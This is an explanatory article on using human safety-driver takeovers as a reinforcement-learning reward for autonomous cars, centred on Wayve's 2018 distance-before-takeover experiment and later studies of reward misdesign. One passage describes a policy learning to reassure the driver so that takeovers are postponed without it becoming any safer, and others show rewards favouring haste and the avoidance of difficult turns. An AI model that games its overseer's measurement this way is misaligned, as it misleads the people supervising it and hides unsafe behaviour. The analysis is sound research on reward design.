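# Human takeovers as a reward signal in autonomous-driving reinforcement learning

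## How a safety driver's takeover becomes a training signal

Companies that develop self-driving cars test them on public roads with a safety driver, who watches the automated system and can take control at any moment. Taking control is called a takeover, though engineers and regulators also call it an intervention or a disengagement. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn as much numerical reward as it can. Since at least 2018, researchers have computed this reward from takeovers.

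Suppose a test car drifts toward the kerb, and the safety driver grabs the wheel and steers back to the middle of the lane. The car's computer stores the time, the camera image, the automated system's last command and the driver's correction. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents similar records of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, though they were driving consumer cars with driver assistance, not test vehicles. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the takeover to ten seconds after it, and combines front video with the automation's commands and the driver's steering and braking.

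A takeover shows that something was wrong with the car's driving, roughly when it went wrong, and what the driver did to correct it. A reward uses the failure and its rough timing, while imitation learning, which trains a system to copy human actions, uses the correction.

The logged time of a takeover only roughly indicates when the car made its mistake. In Wang and Zhou's data, drivers had begun to brake or steer before the logged switch in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved either action, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds, which hardly matters. The larger gap is between the car's mistake and the driver's reaction. A car that enters a bend too fast may not frighten its driver until halfway round, several seconds after the mistake. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used takeovers from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, lists this delay among the reasons why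 training directly on raw takeover data does not reliably improve a car.

A driver who leaves the car alone also provides information. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) tested a method, on real and simulated driving, that treats a takeover as evidence against what the car was doing and the absence of one as evidence in its favour. The driver's correction is most useful when paired with the command it replaced. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) records both for two seconds after each takeover, in a simulator where a rule-based program stands in for the human driver. The same log can be used both to judge the car's behaviour and to correct it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), a study of robot arms, people tended to step in when the arm was struggling to enter a difficult part of the task and hand back control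 once it was through, so their interventions showed both where the difficult parts were and how to get past them.

### Policy, reward, episode, value

The policy is the learned rule that maps what the car observes to steering and speed commands. At every step, the learning system receives a reward, a single number. An episode is one continuous stretch of automated driving that ends with a takeover or when another stopping rule applies.

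A car that travels at 5 metres per second and issues one command per second covers 5 metres per step. If the reward at each step is the distance covered in metres, the episode earns 15 when the safety driver takes over after three steps and 30 when the takeover comes after six. The takeover reduces the total reward only by ending the episode, since no penalty is subtracted for it.

Most reinforcement learning gives later rewards less weight. It multiplies each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 usually written γ, once for every step that separates the reward from the present:

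total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the three-step episode is worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55 and the six-step episode 23.43. The value of a situation is the expected discounted total from there onward under the current policy. Say the car is a little too close to the kerb, and half of the drives from that position end after three steps and half after six. The value of that position is the average of the two totals, about 18.5. Now suppose that steering slightly left would make nine in ten drives last six steps. The value after that turn is about 22.4, so the learning system shifts the policy toward it, without anyone having to program in what a kerb is.

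This is also how a takeover affects commands the car gave some seconds earlier, because those commands led to situations with a low value. With γ = 0.9 the effect is limited, since a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight.

### Copying the driver, and why errors compound

A more direct method is to copy the driver's correction. In behavioural cloning, engineers record competent driving as pairs of what the car observed and what the driver did, then train a policy to predict the action from the observation. This is ordinary supervised learning and needs no reward. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) uses a typical set-up in a driving simulator. The policy receives the last quarter of a second of camera images and other sensor data, and training reduces the difference between its throttle, brake and steering and the expert's.

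Every recorded pair comes from a situation the expert got into, and experts seldom get into bad ones. If a cloned policy steers slightly wrong, the car moves slightly off the expert's line, where there are fewer recorded examples. The policy's next command is then likely to be a little worse, and the one after that worse again. This mismatch between the recorded situations and the ones the policy encounters is called covariate shift, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the result as compounding errors.

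*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how a policy's mistakes can compound. Let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake at any one step, measured in situations the expert reaches, and let the drive last T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be Tε. But one early mistake can take the car into unfamiliar situations, where it may make mistakes at every remaining step. This can happen at any of the T steps and lead to up to T further mistakes, so the expected number can grow as T²ε. For a policy that errs once in 10,000 steps, a drive of 100 steps gives 0.01 expected mistakes if they don't compound and as many as 1 if they do. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the second figure. This is a worst case, which some problems reach but driving may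 not always.

Current driving models still show this pattern. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on turns at junctions. A popular benchmark asks for a four-second plan from one moment of a recorded human drive, and the four models scored on it planned between 86% and 95% of the turns successfully. When the six models had to drive by themselves in photorealistic simulators rebuilt from real driving logs, they completed 36% of the turns on average, and the best completed 68%, even though the rule for success was more lenient. For one model, the researchers could measure how the starting position affected its plans. Inside a junction, its plan strayed from a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human's position, and on 12% when it planned from positions its own driving had produced.

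Errors do not always compound. On straight road, most of the models steered a drifting car back into line. Inside the junction, however, small errors could make the turn fail. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry, toward the side where the model was weaker, the three models they tested this way each failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise completed. Low error on recorded data is therefore poor evidence that a model can drive. One remedy is to have a human supply corrections in situations that the model's own driving produced, and takeovers provide such corrections.

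### Why a driving reward is hard to write

In reinforcement learning, the car can learn from whatever situations its own commands lead to. But it needs a reward, and a good reward function for driving is surprisingly hard to write.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms that researchers have used into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. These conflict with one another. A parked car that starts moving makes progress but also takes on risk, and a penalty for hard braking makes the ride gentler but also discourages emergency stops. Most of the rewards in the review add the terms together, some with weights that the designers set by hand, and the sum can reward absurd behavior. Suppose a reward deducts 1 point for each second of delay and 100 points for a collision, and an obstacle blocks the lane for two minutes.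 Waiting loses 120 points, so the car scores better if it drives into the obstacle. Designers could raise the penalty for collisions, but then a car that still drives badly may learn never to move.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared the scores that nine published rewards give to a trip that ends in a crash halfway and to a car that stays parked. Seven gave the crash the higher score. The researchers then calculated the crash rate below which each reward would score driving above staying parked. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, though one reward was for a racing game and can be excused. Every research team that told Knox and colleagues how it had arrived at its reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked satisfactory.

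Takeovers look attractive as a reward signal because a safety driver weighs progress against risk on the spot, without having to assign a numerical weight to either. They also cost little extra to collect, because test fleets already employ safety drivers. California has required companies to report takeovers since 2014, and cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million test miles there in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). A reward based on takeovers also needs no map or labelled lane, whereas a reward for staying in the centre of the lane requires a system that can locate the lane. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, the first experiment of this kind on a real car, the reward used by Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) required only the car's speed and the moment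 the driver took over.

Takeover data are much harder to get outside the companies. Liu and colleagues say academic researchers have done little with such data because of the lack of open datasets. This lack also helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from simulators.

### Proxy objectives and three ways they fail

People want a car to get them somewhere safely, lawfully and in reasonable comfort. Distance between takeovers is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of that goal. Proxies are often unavoidable, and many work well enough until a system optimises them hard. They can fail in three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

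A proxy can leave out part of the goal. Distance driven before a takeover doesn't measure progress toward a destination, so a car that circled a quiet block all day would score well. Kendall and colleagues noted a similar problem with their own reward. The car might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as a right turn in Britain, where it has to cross oncoming traffic. Recording takeovers more accurately would not fix the omission, because even a perfect record would not show where the passenger wanted to go. The designer has to add that part of the goal.

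A proxy can also suffer from measurement error. Some takeovers follow no fault. Zhou and colleagues exclude "casual" takeovers, in which the driver takes the wheel for a while for reasons unrelated to the car's driving. California has now dropped its reporting requirement because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the figures included precautionary and routine interventions and offered no meaningful insight into safety. Missed faults are more dangerous, as when a driver glances at a mirror and fails to notice a near collision. Drivers also differ in caution. Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious driver may lower a car's distance per takeover while raising its distance per collision. More data will average out random errors, but not the bias of a driver who always takes over near lorries. A policy trained on that driver's takeovers will learn to keep away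 from lorries whether or not it handles them well.

Finally, the learner may be able to influence the measurement. Drivers take over when they become worried, and how worried they become depends partly on the car's driving style. Suppose two policies approach a pedestrian crossing with the same inadequate margin, but one brakes late and abruptly while the other eases off slightly at the start, which reassures the driver, and then carries on much as before. The smoother policy will get fewer takeovers and more reward without being any safer. This requires no intention to deceive, since training reinforces whatever postpones the takeover. In a single drive, the effect looks like measurement error caused by a driver misjudging the danger. Over the course of training, however, a policy that is rewarded for this gets better at causing the misjudgement.

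## The 2018 experiment that rewarded distance before takeover

In 2018 Wayve, then a small start-up in Cambridge, England, trained a car to follow a lane by rewarding the distance it drove before its safety driver took over. In 2007 Martin Riedmiller and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train a real car to follow a line of GPS positions in a place without obstacles, but their reward measured at every step how far the car had strayed from the line. Wayve's car was given a camera image of the road, and its reward did not measure how well it was keeping to the lane before the driver took over. Alex Kendall, a co-founder of Wayve, and his colleagues describe the result as the first use of deep reinforcement learning, which represents the policy with a multi-layered neural network, on a full-sized car.

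### Speed as the reward, takeover as the end

The reward at each step is the car's forward speed, so an episode's undiscounted rewards add up to the distance driven, apart from a constant factor. But the team used a discount factor of 0.9, so the algorithm was maximising the distance the car would cover in the near future.

Kendall and colleagues are less clear about what ended an episode. In describing their method, they write that an episode ends when the car breaks a traffic rule. In their simulator it ended when the car left its lane, and on the real car it ended when the safety driver took over or the speed passed 10 km/h.

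These rules can end an episode at different times, because a takeover depends on the driver's decision as well as the car's position. The difference was probably small in this experiment, since the driver took over soon after the simulator's rule would have ended the episode, once the car had left the lane and could not recover. Waiting may still have made the policy worse, because "conservative" termination, which presumably means ending episodes early, gave a better policy in the simulator. An episode could also end without any human judgement if the car exceeded 10 km/h, which counted the same as a takeover. Rewarding speed pushes the policy toward that limit during training.

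### The training loop

The car was a modified Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle that weighs about 500 kg, and all the computation ran on board. At each step, the policy received one image from a forward-facing camera on the roof, plus the car's speed and steering angle. It returned a steering angle and a target speed, and a conventional controller worked the throttle to reach that speed. Kendall and colleagues had also tried a policy that chose from a fixed set of commands, which was somewhat easier to train but made the simulated car drive jerkily.

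The learning algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a standard method that the team deliberately left unadapted to driving. DDPG trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates Q(s, a), the value of giving command a in situation s. The critic learns by moving its estimate toward a target that the computer can work out one step later:

target = r + γ(1 − d) × Q(s′, a′)

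Here r is the reward the car just received, s′ is the situation it has reached, and a′ is the command the actor would give there. The flag d is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise.

Suppose again that a car earns 5 per step and the critic rates the next situation at 40. The target is then 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 41. If the driver takes over instead, d becomes 1, the second term becomes zero and the target drops to 5. Once the critic has learned this low value, the command one step earlier gets a target of 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, and the command before that gets 13.55. Over repeated passes through the data, the effect of the takeover spreads back to the command that sent the car off course. Meanwhile, the actor shifts its commands toward those the critic rates higher.

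The car stored its steps in a buffer, and training drew on old steps as well as new ones. DDPG allows this because it is an off-policy method, which can learn from commands the current policy would not give. The team most often sampled the steps where the critic's estimate had been furthest from its target. An unexpected takeover is such a step, so training used the few takeovers in the buffer disproportionately often.

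A policy that always gave its best guess would rarely discover a better command, so during training the system added random noise to the actor's output. Each noise value kept part of the previous one (40%, in the settings that worked best in simulation), which made the car drift a little instead of jittering. Stronger noise exposes the algorithm to more situations but makes the car harder for a safety driver to anticipate. Kendall and colleagues had to balance these two effects, which isn't necessary with a simulated driver.

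After a takeover, the driver needed about 10 seconds to steer the car back to the centre of the lane. Meanwhile, the computer began 250 optimisation steps, each on a batch of 64 stored driving steps. It finished after about 25 seconds, and then the next episode started. The team skipped the optimisation in the earliest episodes to collect more varied driving. They also ran the policy in test episodes without noise or learning, and continued training until the reward in these tests stopped rising.

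### The undo command

Some episodes ended for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, often because another driver wanted to use the road. For these cases the team built an "undo" command, which discarded the episode and restored the model to its state before the episode.

The undo command corrects one kind of measurement error, a takeover when the car has made no mistake. Without it, the critic would have learned to assign a low value to good driving. The best run took only 11 episodes, so a single such error would have been a sizeable part of the data.

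Undoing episodes works only if someone judges each takeover soon after it happens, and that person's judgement becomes part of the reward. An operator who undid episodes in which the car had merely seemed unlucky would change what the policy learned. The published results give the number of training episodes but not how many were undone, so it is hard to tell how much this filtering mattered. The decision was probably easy on one empty road with the researchers present, but a company with thousands of logged takeovers would need another way to make it.

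### Compressing the camera image

A takeover carries very little information because it marks only when an episode ends. From a handful of takeovers, the networks must learn which parts of an image matter for steering. Kendall and colleagues made this easier by compressing the image first.

The team used a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the image from that list. Training penalises the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. A second penalty keeps the lists close to a standard bell-curve distribution, which discourages the encoder from giving every image an arbitrary code. Neither penalty depends on takeovers or labels, so every camera frame is usable. The team trained the autoencoder on board the car, using images from five episodes of purely random driving.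 The actor and critic then took its short lists as input instead of the raw pixels.

The compression made little difference in the simulator but helped a great deal on the road, which Kendall and colleagues attributed to the greater visual complexity of real scenes. The method's obvious weakness is that an autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the image, so it may favor a large tree over a faint lane edge. The researchers concluded that rewards and takeovers should influence what the encoder keeps, but this is difficult because the consequence of a mistake may come many steps after the image that mattered.

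### Results on 250 metres of road

The experiment took place on a 250-metre section of private road. Kendall and colleagues compared the two learned policies with random commands and with a policy that drove straight at constant speed.

| Policy | Training episodes | Distance driven in training | Training time | Distance per takeover in the test | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
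| Random commands | – | – | – | 7.35 m | 34 |
| Straight ahead | – | – | – | 22.7 m | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 m | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | – | 0 |

The straight-ahead policy is the more useful comparison. It needed 11 takeovers, so the road had too many bends to drive without steering. The policy trained on compressed images drove the whole road without a takeover, although it had covered less than the road's length in training.

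The training episodes were short, averaging about 8.5 metres with raw images, hardly more than random commands achieved. Yet the resulting policy drove 143 metres in the test. The gap is partly because the average includes the earliest episodes and partly because noise disturbed the car throughout training. Distance per takeover during training can therefore be a poor guide to how well the policy drives without the noise.

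These are small numbers. For the two untrained policies, takeovers multiplied by distance per takeover comes to 250 metres, which suggests that each figure describes a single trip down the road. The raw-image result doesn't fit, since one takeover in 250 metres would give 250 metres per takeover, but 143.2 metres may be where the takeover happened. Kendall and colleagues report only the best run for each model, so readers cannot tell how often training failed or whether the advantage of 11 episodes over 35 would hold if training were repeated a few times.

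The 15 minutes also exclude the preparation. The team had built a driving simulator in a video-game engine, which generated a new country road for each episode and varied the road's texture and markings. In the simulator, where leaving the lane did no harm, they chose the learning rate, the discount factor, the number of optimisation steps and the rule for ending an episode. The simulated car learned to follow a lane within 10 episodes, and most of the settings carried over to the Twizy, though the noise needed adjusting. The networks on the real car started from random values, but the settings chosen in simulation made such fast learning possible.

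Still, a signal made up of speed and a handful of episode endings was enough to train a policy that steered round real bends. The road was short, with no traffic or junctions, and the car had no destination beyond the end of the lane. The low speed also mattered, because at 10 km/h a safety driver can wait until the car is beyond recovery, so the takeover marks an actual failure. At 50 km/h the driver would have to predict failure and act before it happened, and the reward would then depend much more on how accurate or overcautious that prediction was.

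### The limits the researchers named

Kendall and colleagues acknowledged most of this. Their reward does not account for a navigation goal, and they noted that it might favour avoiding difficult manoeuvres. They suggested that future rewards could depend on the route command given to the car.

They also called the reward "incredibly sparse" and expected it to become sparser, because a car that drives better gives its safety driver fewer reasons to take over. The table shows how fast this happens. Random commands led to a takeover about every 7 metres, and the best policy drove 250 metres without one. After that, another clean trip mostly confirms the critic's existing estimates. The car still earns reward for its speed, but that reward doesn't distinguish a trip down the middle of the lane from one in which the car nearly left it. The researchers thought that a driver better than a human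 would probably require a more effective reward, and that designing it would raise safety and ethical questions.

Elsewhere they were more optimistic, writing that the framework was general enough to scale to more complex driving with more data, more vehicles and larger models. The experiment provides no evidence for this, and the weakening signal counts against it. A larger fleet would collect more takeovers, but it would need to keep growing as the cars improved.

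### What later experiments changed

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on a full-size car. Studies in this field rarely use real cars. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the overwhelming majority of deep reinforcement learning studies had stayed in simulation, although that result might be expected from a review centred on one simulator, CARLA.

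The closest thing to a replication used the Donkey car, a small self-driving kit that costs about $250. In *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Viitala, Boney and colleagues (2020) argued that few research groups could reproduce a result that needed a full-sized car, so they ran the kit on three indoor tracks roughly 7 metres long. The car moved at a fixed speed and earned 1 point per step, so its reward again measured distance, but it now lost 10 points for leaving the track. A simple image-processing rule detected most of these departures, and a person ended the episode only when the rule failed. Viitala and colleagues called the departures disengagements, although detecting them took hardly any human judgement.

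Their evidence is better than Wayve's in one respect, because they trained each system five times on each track. The stronger algorithm, Dreamer, learns a predictive model of the car's surroundings and trains its driving policy in that model. It mastered every track within about five minutes of driving. The other algorithm combined an autoencoder with a method related to DDPG and needed almost twice as many disengagements. The repeated runs show that fast learning from this kind of signal is repeatable, at least on a small track.

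Policies trained on the first track completed all three tracks, but those trained on the third, which had only sharp right-angle bends, earned less than a quarter of the maximum reward on the second. Wayve tested its car on the road where it had trained, so its result doesn't show whether the car would fail in a similar way on other roads.

Other researchers have tried to remove the need for a person to put the car back. *FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023) trained a radio-controlled car that needed one slow demonstration of the course, then practised by itself and recovered automatically from collisions. Within 20 minutes its driving was comparable to a human expert's. *ReBound* (2026) trained a separate policy to recover the car after a crash. In a single training run on a real laboratory track, the driving policy improved substantially after about 600 episodes and later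 drove continuous laps. Automatic recovery saves labour, but the car must be able to crash safely, which rules out training on public roads.

In *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation* (2020), Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues kept the distance reward and the full-size car but trained in a simulator, so the failures happened there. Their program, VISTA, takes video from a human drive and shifts the viewpoint to show what the camera would have seen if the car had been slightly to one side or turned at an angle. The simulated car earned 1 point per step until it was more than a metre from the human's path, which counted as an intervention. Training continued until the car could drive 10 km without an intervention.

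Amini and colleagues then put the policy in a Toyota Prius on rural roads it had never encountered. The policy only steered, at a constant 20 km/h, and a test driver intervened if the car left its lane. It covered more than 10 km without a takeover, while a policy trained in a conventional simulator with randomised scenery needed one every 220 metres. This is much stronger evidence that a distance reward can produce good lane following than the 250 metres of familiar road. It is weaker evidence for takeovers as a training signal, because training used a fixed rule about lane position instead of human takeovers.

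In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead kept the human driver and gave no reward for distance or other progress. They trained a vehicle from scratch on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. Their method has no episodes. When the driver takes over, the method assigns a high value to the driver's command and a low value to the command it replaced, then spreads these values to other situations. The vehicle also received much more information than Wayve's, including obstacle distances from a laser scanner, its offset from the lane centre and the next 30 checkpoints on its route.

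Li and colleagues report about two hours of training, although 100,000 steps at 10 per second would take nearly 2.8 hours. The takeover rate fell at first, jumped at around 50,000 steps when the vehicle began to meet traffic and pedestrians, and then fell again. The jump reflects harder conditions, not necessarily worse driving. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its route without a takeover, and it later handled an obstacle, a stationary vehicle and a busy junction on a second route.

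Wayve soon moved on from the 2018 design as well. Packt Hub reported that the company trained a driving policy inside a simulator learned from real driving data. Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) then described a car that had learned from 30 hours of human driving to follow a chosen route through city traffic. Wayve tested the system over 35 km on two urban routes outside the training data. The car now learned mainly by imitation, but Wayve also listed takeovers as a useful signal, describing the takeover itself as "negative reinforcement learning" and the driver's correction as material for supervised learning. Wayve concluded that learning a robust policy efficiently requires both demonstrations and mistakes. According to IoT Insider, the company now offers rides in London through Uber, with a licensed driver still on board to supervise.

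Takeovers from production cars have since provided far more training data than the Twizy's 11 episodes, but without the distance reward. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a driving model offline on 11,162 takeover recordings from three Chinese cities. They shifted the drivers' corrections earlier to make up for late reactions, and trained a scoring network to choose between the shifted corrections, the recorded driving and the model's own plans. In scenes reconstructed from real drives, the model's success rate rose from 70.87% to 81.60%, compared with 75.30% for copying the recorded driving directly.

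## What the distance reward prefers

One way to test a reward is to describe two ways of driving, calculate the total reward for each, and check that the better one scores higher. Kendall and colleagues meant to reward the distance driven before a takeover, but with their discount factor of 0.9, a car can score higher by driving a much shorter distance slightly faster.

### Speed against takeovers

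The calculations in this section are this text's own unless they name a source. Assume that the car covers the same distance v at every step, and that the driver takes over with the same probability p at the end of every step. A takeover ends the episode, so no later reward counts. The car earns v immediately and then, with probability 1 − p, faces the same prospects one step later, when the discount factor γ shrinks them. If V is the value of driving this way, then

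V = v + γ(1 − p)V

and solving for V gives

V = v / (1 − γ(1 − p))

A careful policy might average one takeover per 1,000 steps, while a hasty one drives 10% faster but averages one per 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, the careful policy has a value of 9.91v and the hasty one 10.09v, so training favours the hasty one. Without discounting, the formula becomes v/p, the average distance before a takeover, and the careful policy scores far higher, with 1,000v against 110v.

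How bad this is depends on how long a step lasts. A diagram of the car's software in the 2018 paper shows the loop from camera image to driving command running ten times a second. If each pass through the loop is one learning step, the careful policy at 8 km/h drives 222 metres between takeovers on average, and the hasty one at 8.8 km/h drives 24. Discounting makes this difference matter little, because about nine-tenths of the value of uninterrupted driving comes from the next 2.2 seconds. A takeover reduces the careful policy's return only by the discounted value of the driving it cuts off, which is about nine steps, or 2 metres.

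The example is sensitive to the discount factor, and the careful policy would score higher with any value above about 0.92. The 10 km/h limit also left little room for such trades, since a car driving at 9.5 km/h could not go 10% faster without ending the episode. The results show no sign of the problem either, as the best policy drove the whole road without a takeover. But on a public road, where a car might choose between 30 and 50 km/h, a policy could gain far more from speed.

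### Waiting for the road to clear

Suppose a van blocks the lane and will move off in ten steps. A car that waits gets no reward for ten steps and then drives freely, which is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of driving freely now. If the car instead pulls out around the van at once, assume the result is either an immediate takeover, worth nothing, or free driving. Pulling out then scores higher as long as the chance of a takeover is below 65%, even though it saves only one second at 10 Hz.

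The table repeats both calculations for larger discount factors and longer waits, again at ten steps per second. The second column shows how much faster the hasty policy would have to drive to make up for its extra takeovers. The columns after it show the highest chance of a takeover at which pulling out still scores at least as well as waiting.

| Discount factor | Extra speed needed | 1-second wait | 10-second wait | 30-second wait |
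|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 81% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.999 | 450% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

With a discount factor closer to 1, the car is much less reckless about avoiding short waits. Even at 0.999, though, it would take a one-in-four chance of a takeover to avoid waiting half a minute at a red light.

Researchers don't usually choose the discount factor with such trade-offs in mind. Knox and colleagues note that undiscounted reward is generally considered the correct measure for tasks with a natural end, such as a trip, and that researchers discount it because this helps deep reinforcement learning. But discounting can also change which driving behavior scores highest.

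Removing the discount would not help if the lane never cleared, for example because a fallen tree blocked it. A car that stops earns nothing from then on, so any manoeuvre with some chance of getting past the tree scores higher than stopping. Even if there is no way past, a car that keeps going until the driver takes over travels a few metres further, and so scores higher, than one that stops at a safe distance. Unlike the hand-written rewards described earlier, the distance reward deducts nothing for delay, but it leads to much the same result because it rewards only movement.

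### Severity, comfort and other people

The formula counts every takeover equally, whatever the driver prevented. Suppose one policy's takeovers all happen when the car drifts over the lane marking on an empty road, and another's when the car fails to stop for pedestrians. If both policies drive at the same speed and are taken over equally often, they get the same score. If the second drives 1% faster, it scores higher. Knox and colleagues similarly object that miles per takeover ignores how severe the outcome would have been, as well as how difficult the roads were and which version of the software was driving.

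In a simulator, designers can grade failures by severity because the car can crash. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a flat penalty is the same for a minor low-speed collision as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Since damage is extremely difficult to calculate on real roads, they suggest using the car's speed at impact. But a takeover usually prevents the impact, so a designer would have to estimate what would have happened without it, perhaps from the car's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle when the driver took over.

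Comfort and the interests of other road users affect the distance reward only if they lead the driver to take over. A car that brakes sharply at every junction or passes cyclists too closely loses no reward unless the driver intervenes. As long as the driver doesn't, training will favour even a small gain in speed, however uncomfortable the ride.

Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving reward should probably measure: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. By their count, distance per takeover covers only two attributes, the distance travelled and the number of undesirable events. The ten rewards they examined in detail also each lacked at least one item on the list, and nine of the papers in the 2024 review left out comfort.

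### Avoiding difficult turns

The distance reward can lead a car to avoid difficult turns, as Kendall and colleagues warned. Suppose a car in Britain reaches a junction where a left turn leads to a takeover 1% of the time and a right turn 10% of the time. If the roads beyond are equally good, turning left is worth 0.99 of the value of driving on without a takeover and turning right 0.90, so the car learns to turn left. Even if training reduced the risk of the right turn to 2%, turning left would still score higher. A car that has stopped turning right also gets almost no more practice at right turns, so it is unlikely to improve at them. Its distance per takeover would still go up, making it appear to drive better.

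As a remedy, Kendall and colleagues suggested a reward that depends on the route command, but they left the details to future work. In a simple version, the policy would receive a command from a route planner, such as "turn right," along with the camera image, and distance would count only if the car followed the command. CIRL, another 2018 system, did something similar in a simulator. According to Knox and colleagues, its reward penalized steering in a direction that seemed wrong for the current command, such as left during a right turn.

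A command gives the car a reason to attempt the turn, but not to wait for a safe gap in the traffic. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps per second, a five-second wait reduces the value of the remaining drive to 0.5% of what it was. Turning at once would score higher unless the chance of a takeover was above 99.5%. With a factor of 0.99, the threshold would still be about 39%. A reward that makes the car follow a route therefore also needs a longer horizon, or the car will stop avoiding turns but make them too soon.

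Progress along a route is also hard to measure well. Knox and colleagues considered a reward equal to the share of the route completed. Under this reward, a car that always stops halfway earns as much on average as one that completes half its trips and never sets out on the others, though the researchers would much rather have the second car for their own commutes.

### Checking a reward before using it

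Knox and colleagues make this kind of comparison more systematic by proposing eight sanity checks that a designer can apply to a reward, most of them before training. Two are especially relevant here.

The first check compares preference orderings. If people agree that one trip is better than another, the reward should score it higher. Seven of the nine rewards that the researchers could test failed this check because they scored a crash halfway through the trip above staying parked.

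The second check finds the level of risk at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Let G be the total reward of a trip and q the probability that the trip succeeds. The reward is indifferent when

G(parked) = q × G(success) + (1 − q) × G(crash)

In an example from Knox and colleagues, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. The break-even success rate is q = 0.25, so driving scores higher than staying parked whenever the car completes more than one trip for every three crashes. If a full trip is 1 km and crashes happen halfway, the car breaks even at only 0.83 km per collision.

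The strictest of the nine rewards came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It subtracted 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) points for a collision, with speed in metres per second. A policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenage drivers in the researchers' comparison would still have been acceptable under this reward. This is partly because LeTS-Drive also deducted 0.1 points per step, so a car that stood still for a full two-minute episode lost 120 points. The trips were also short, about 40 metres by the researchers' estimate, so even a few successful trips per crash covered very little distance.

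The 2018 distance-reward paper was one of 19 publications in the survey by Knox and colleagues, and it did well on their check for reward shaping. Reward shaping means rewarding behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of rewarding the desired outcome. They were confident that 13 of the publications did this and that four, including the 2018 paper, did not. But the paper was not one of the ten whose rewards they analysed in detail, so they published no results for it on preference orderings or risk.

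The 2018 reward fails both checks. A parked car earns nothing, while a car that crashes halfway along the 250-metre road earns 125 metres. Even a policy that is certain to crash scores higher than staying parked, so no probability of crashing makes the two equal.

A reward that tolerates failure is a sensible way to start, because the safety driver was there to prevent crashes, a takeover at 10 km/h on a private road does little harm, and the car has to drive to learn. It also avoids a problem with some rewards that include penalties, where the car learns to stand still.

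Knox and colleagues consider a version of this defence and reply that the right tolerance depends on how well the car already drives. They suggest either starting from a policy that is already good or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper level as the policy improves. The distance reward has no penalty to raise, so the tolerance that suited the first 15 minutes of training would still apply when the car was nearly ready for passengers.

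Another check is whether a paper fully describes its reward, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and length of a time step. Only one of the ten papers did. Readers need the length of a time step to tell how heavily the car discounts future rewards, because a discount factor of 0.9 means a horizon of a second or two at ten steps per second, but ten times as long at one step per second.

### Penalising danger before it leads to a crash

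Researchers have recently tried to make rewards more sensitive to risk. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, where software detects the failures and no human takes over.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for dangerous situations to a reward for progress. The penalty applies within an elliptical zone around each nearby vehicle or obstacle and rises as the car gets closer. Part of it uses fixed clearances, and part depends on the distance the car would need to stop if it accelerated for 0.3 seconds and then braked only moderately. With the published settings, this distance is about 5.7 metres for a car approaching an obstacle at 4 metres per second and about 2.7 metres at 2 metres per second. Slowing down therefore reduces the penalty well before a collision.

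The reward also deals with two of the problems above. The penalty for a collision depends on speed and is twice as large at top speed as near standstill. There is no penalty for running out of time, so the reward doesn't directly discourage a long wait at a junction.

The researchers trained three policies in the CARLA driving simulator, each with a different reward, and tested them at junctions that had no traffic lights and were not used in training. The first reward covered progress and traffic rules, the second added driving style and comfort, and the third added the risk penalty. All three also penalised collisions and leaving the road, so even the first was stricter than the 2018 reward. In each cell, the first figure is for the lightest traffic and the second for the heaviest.

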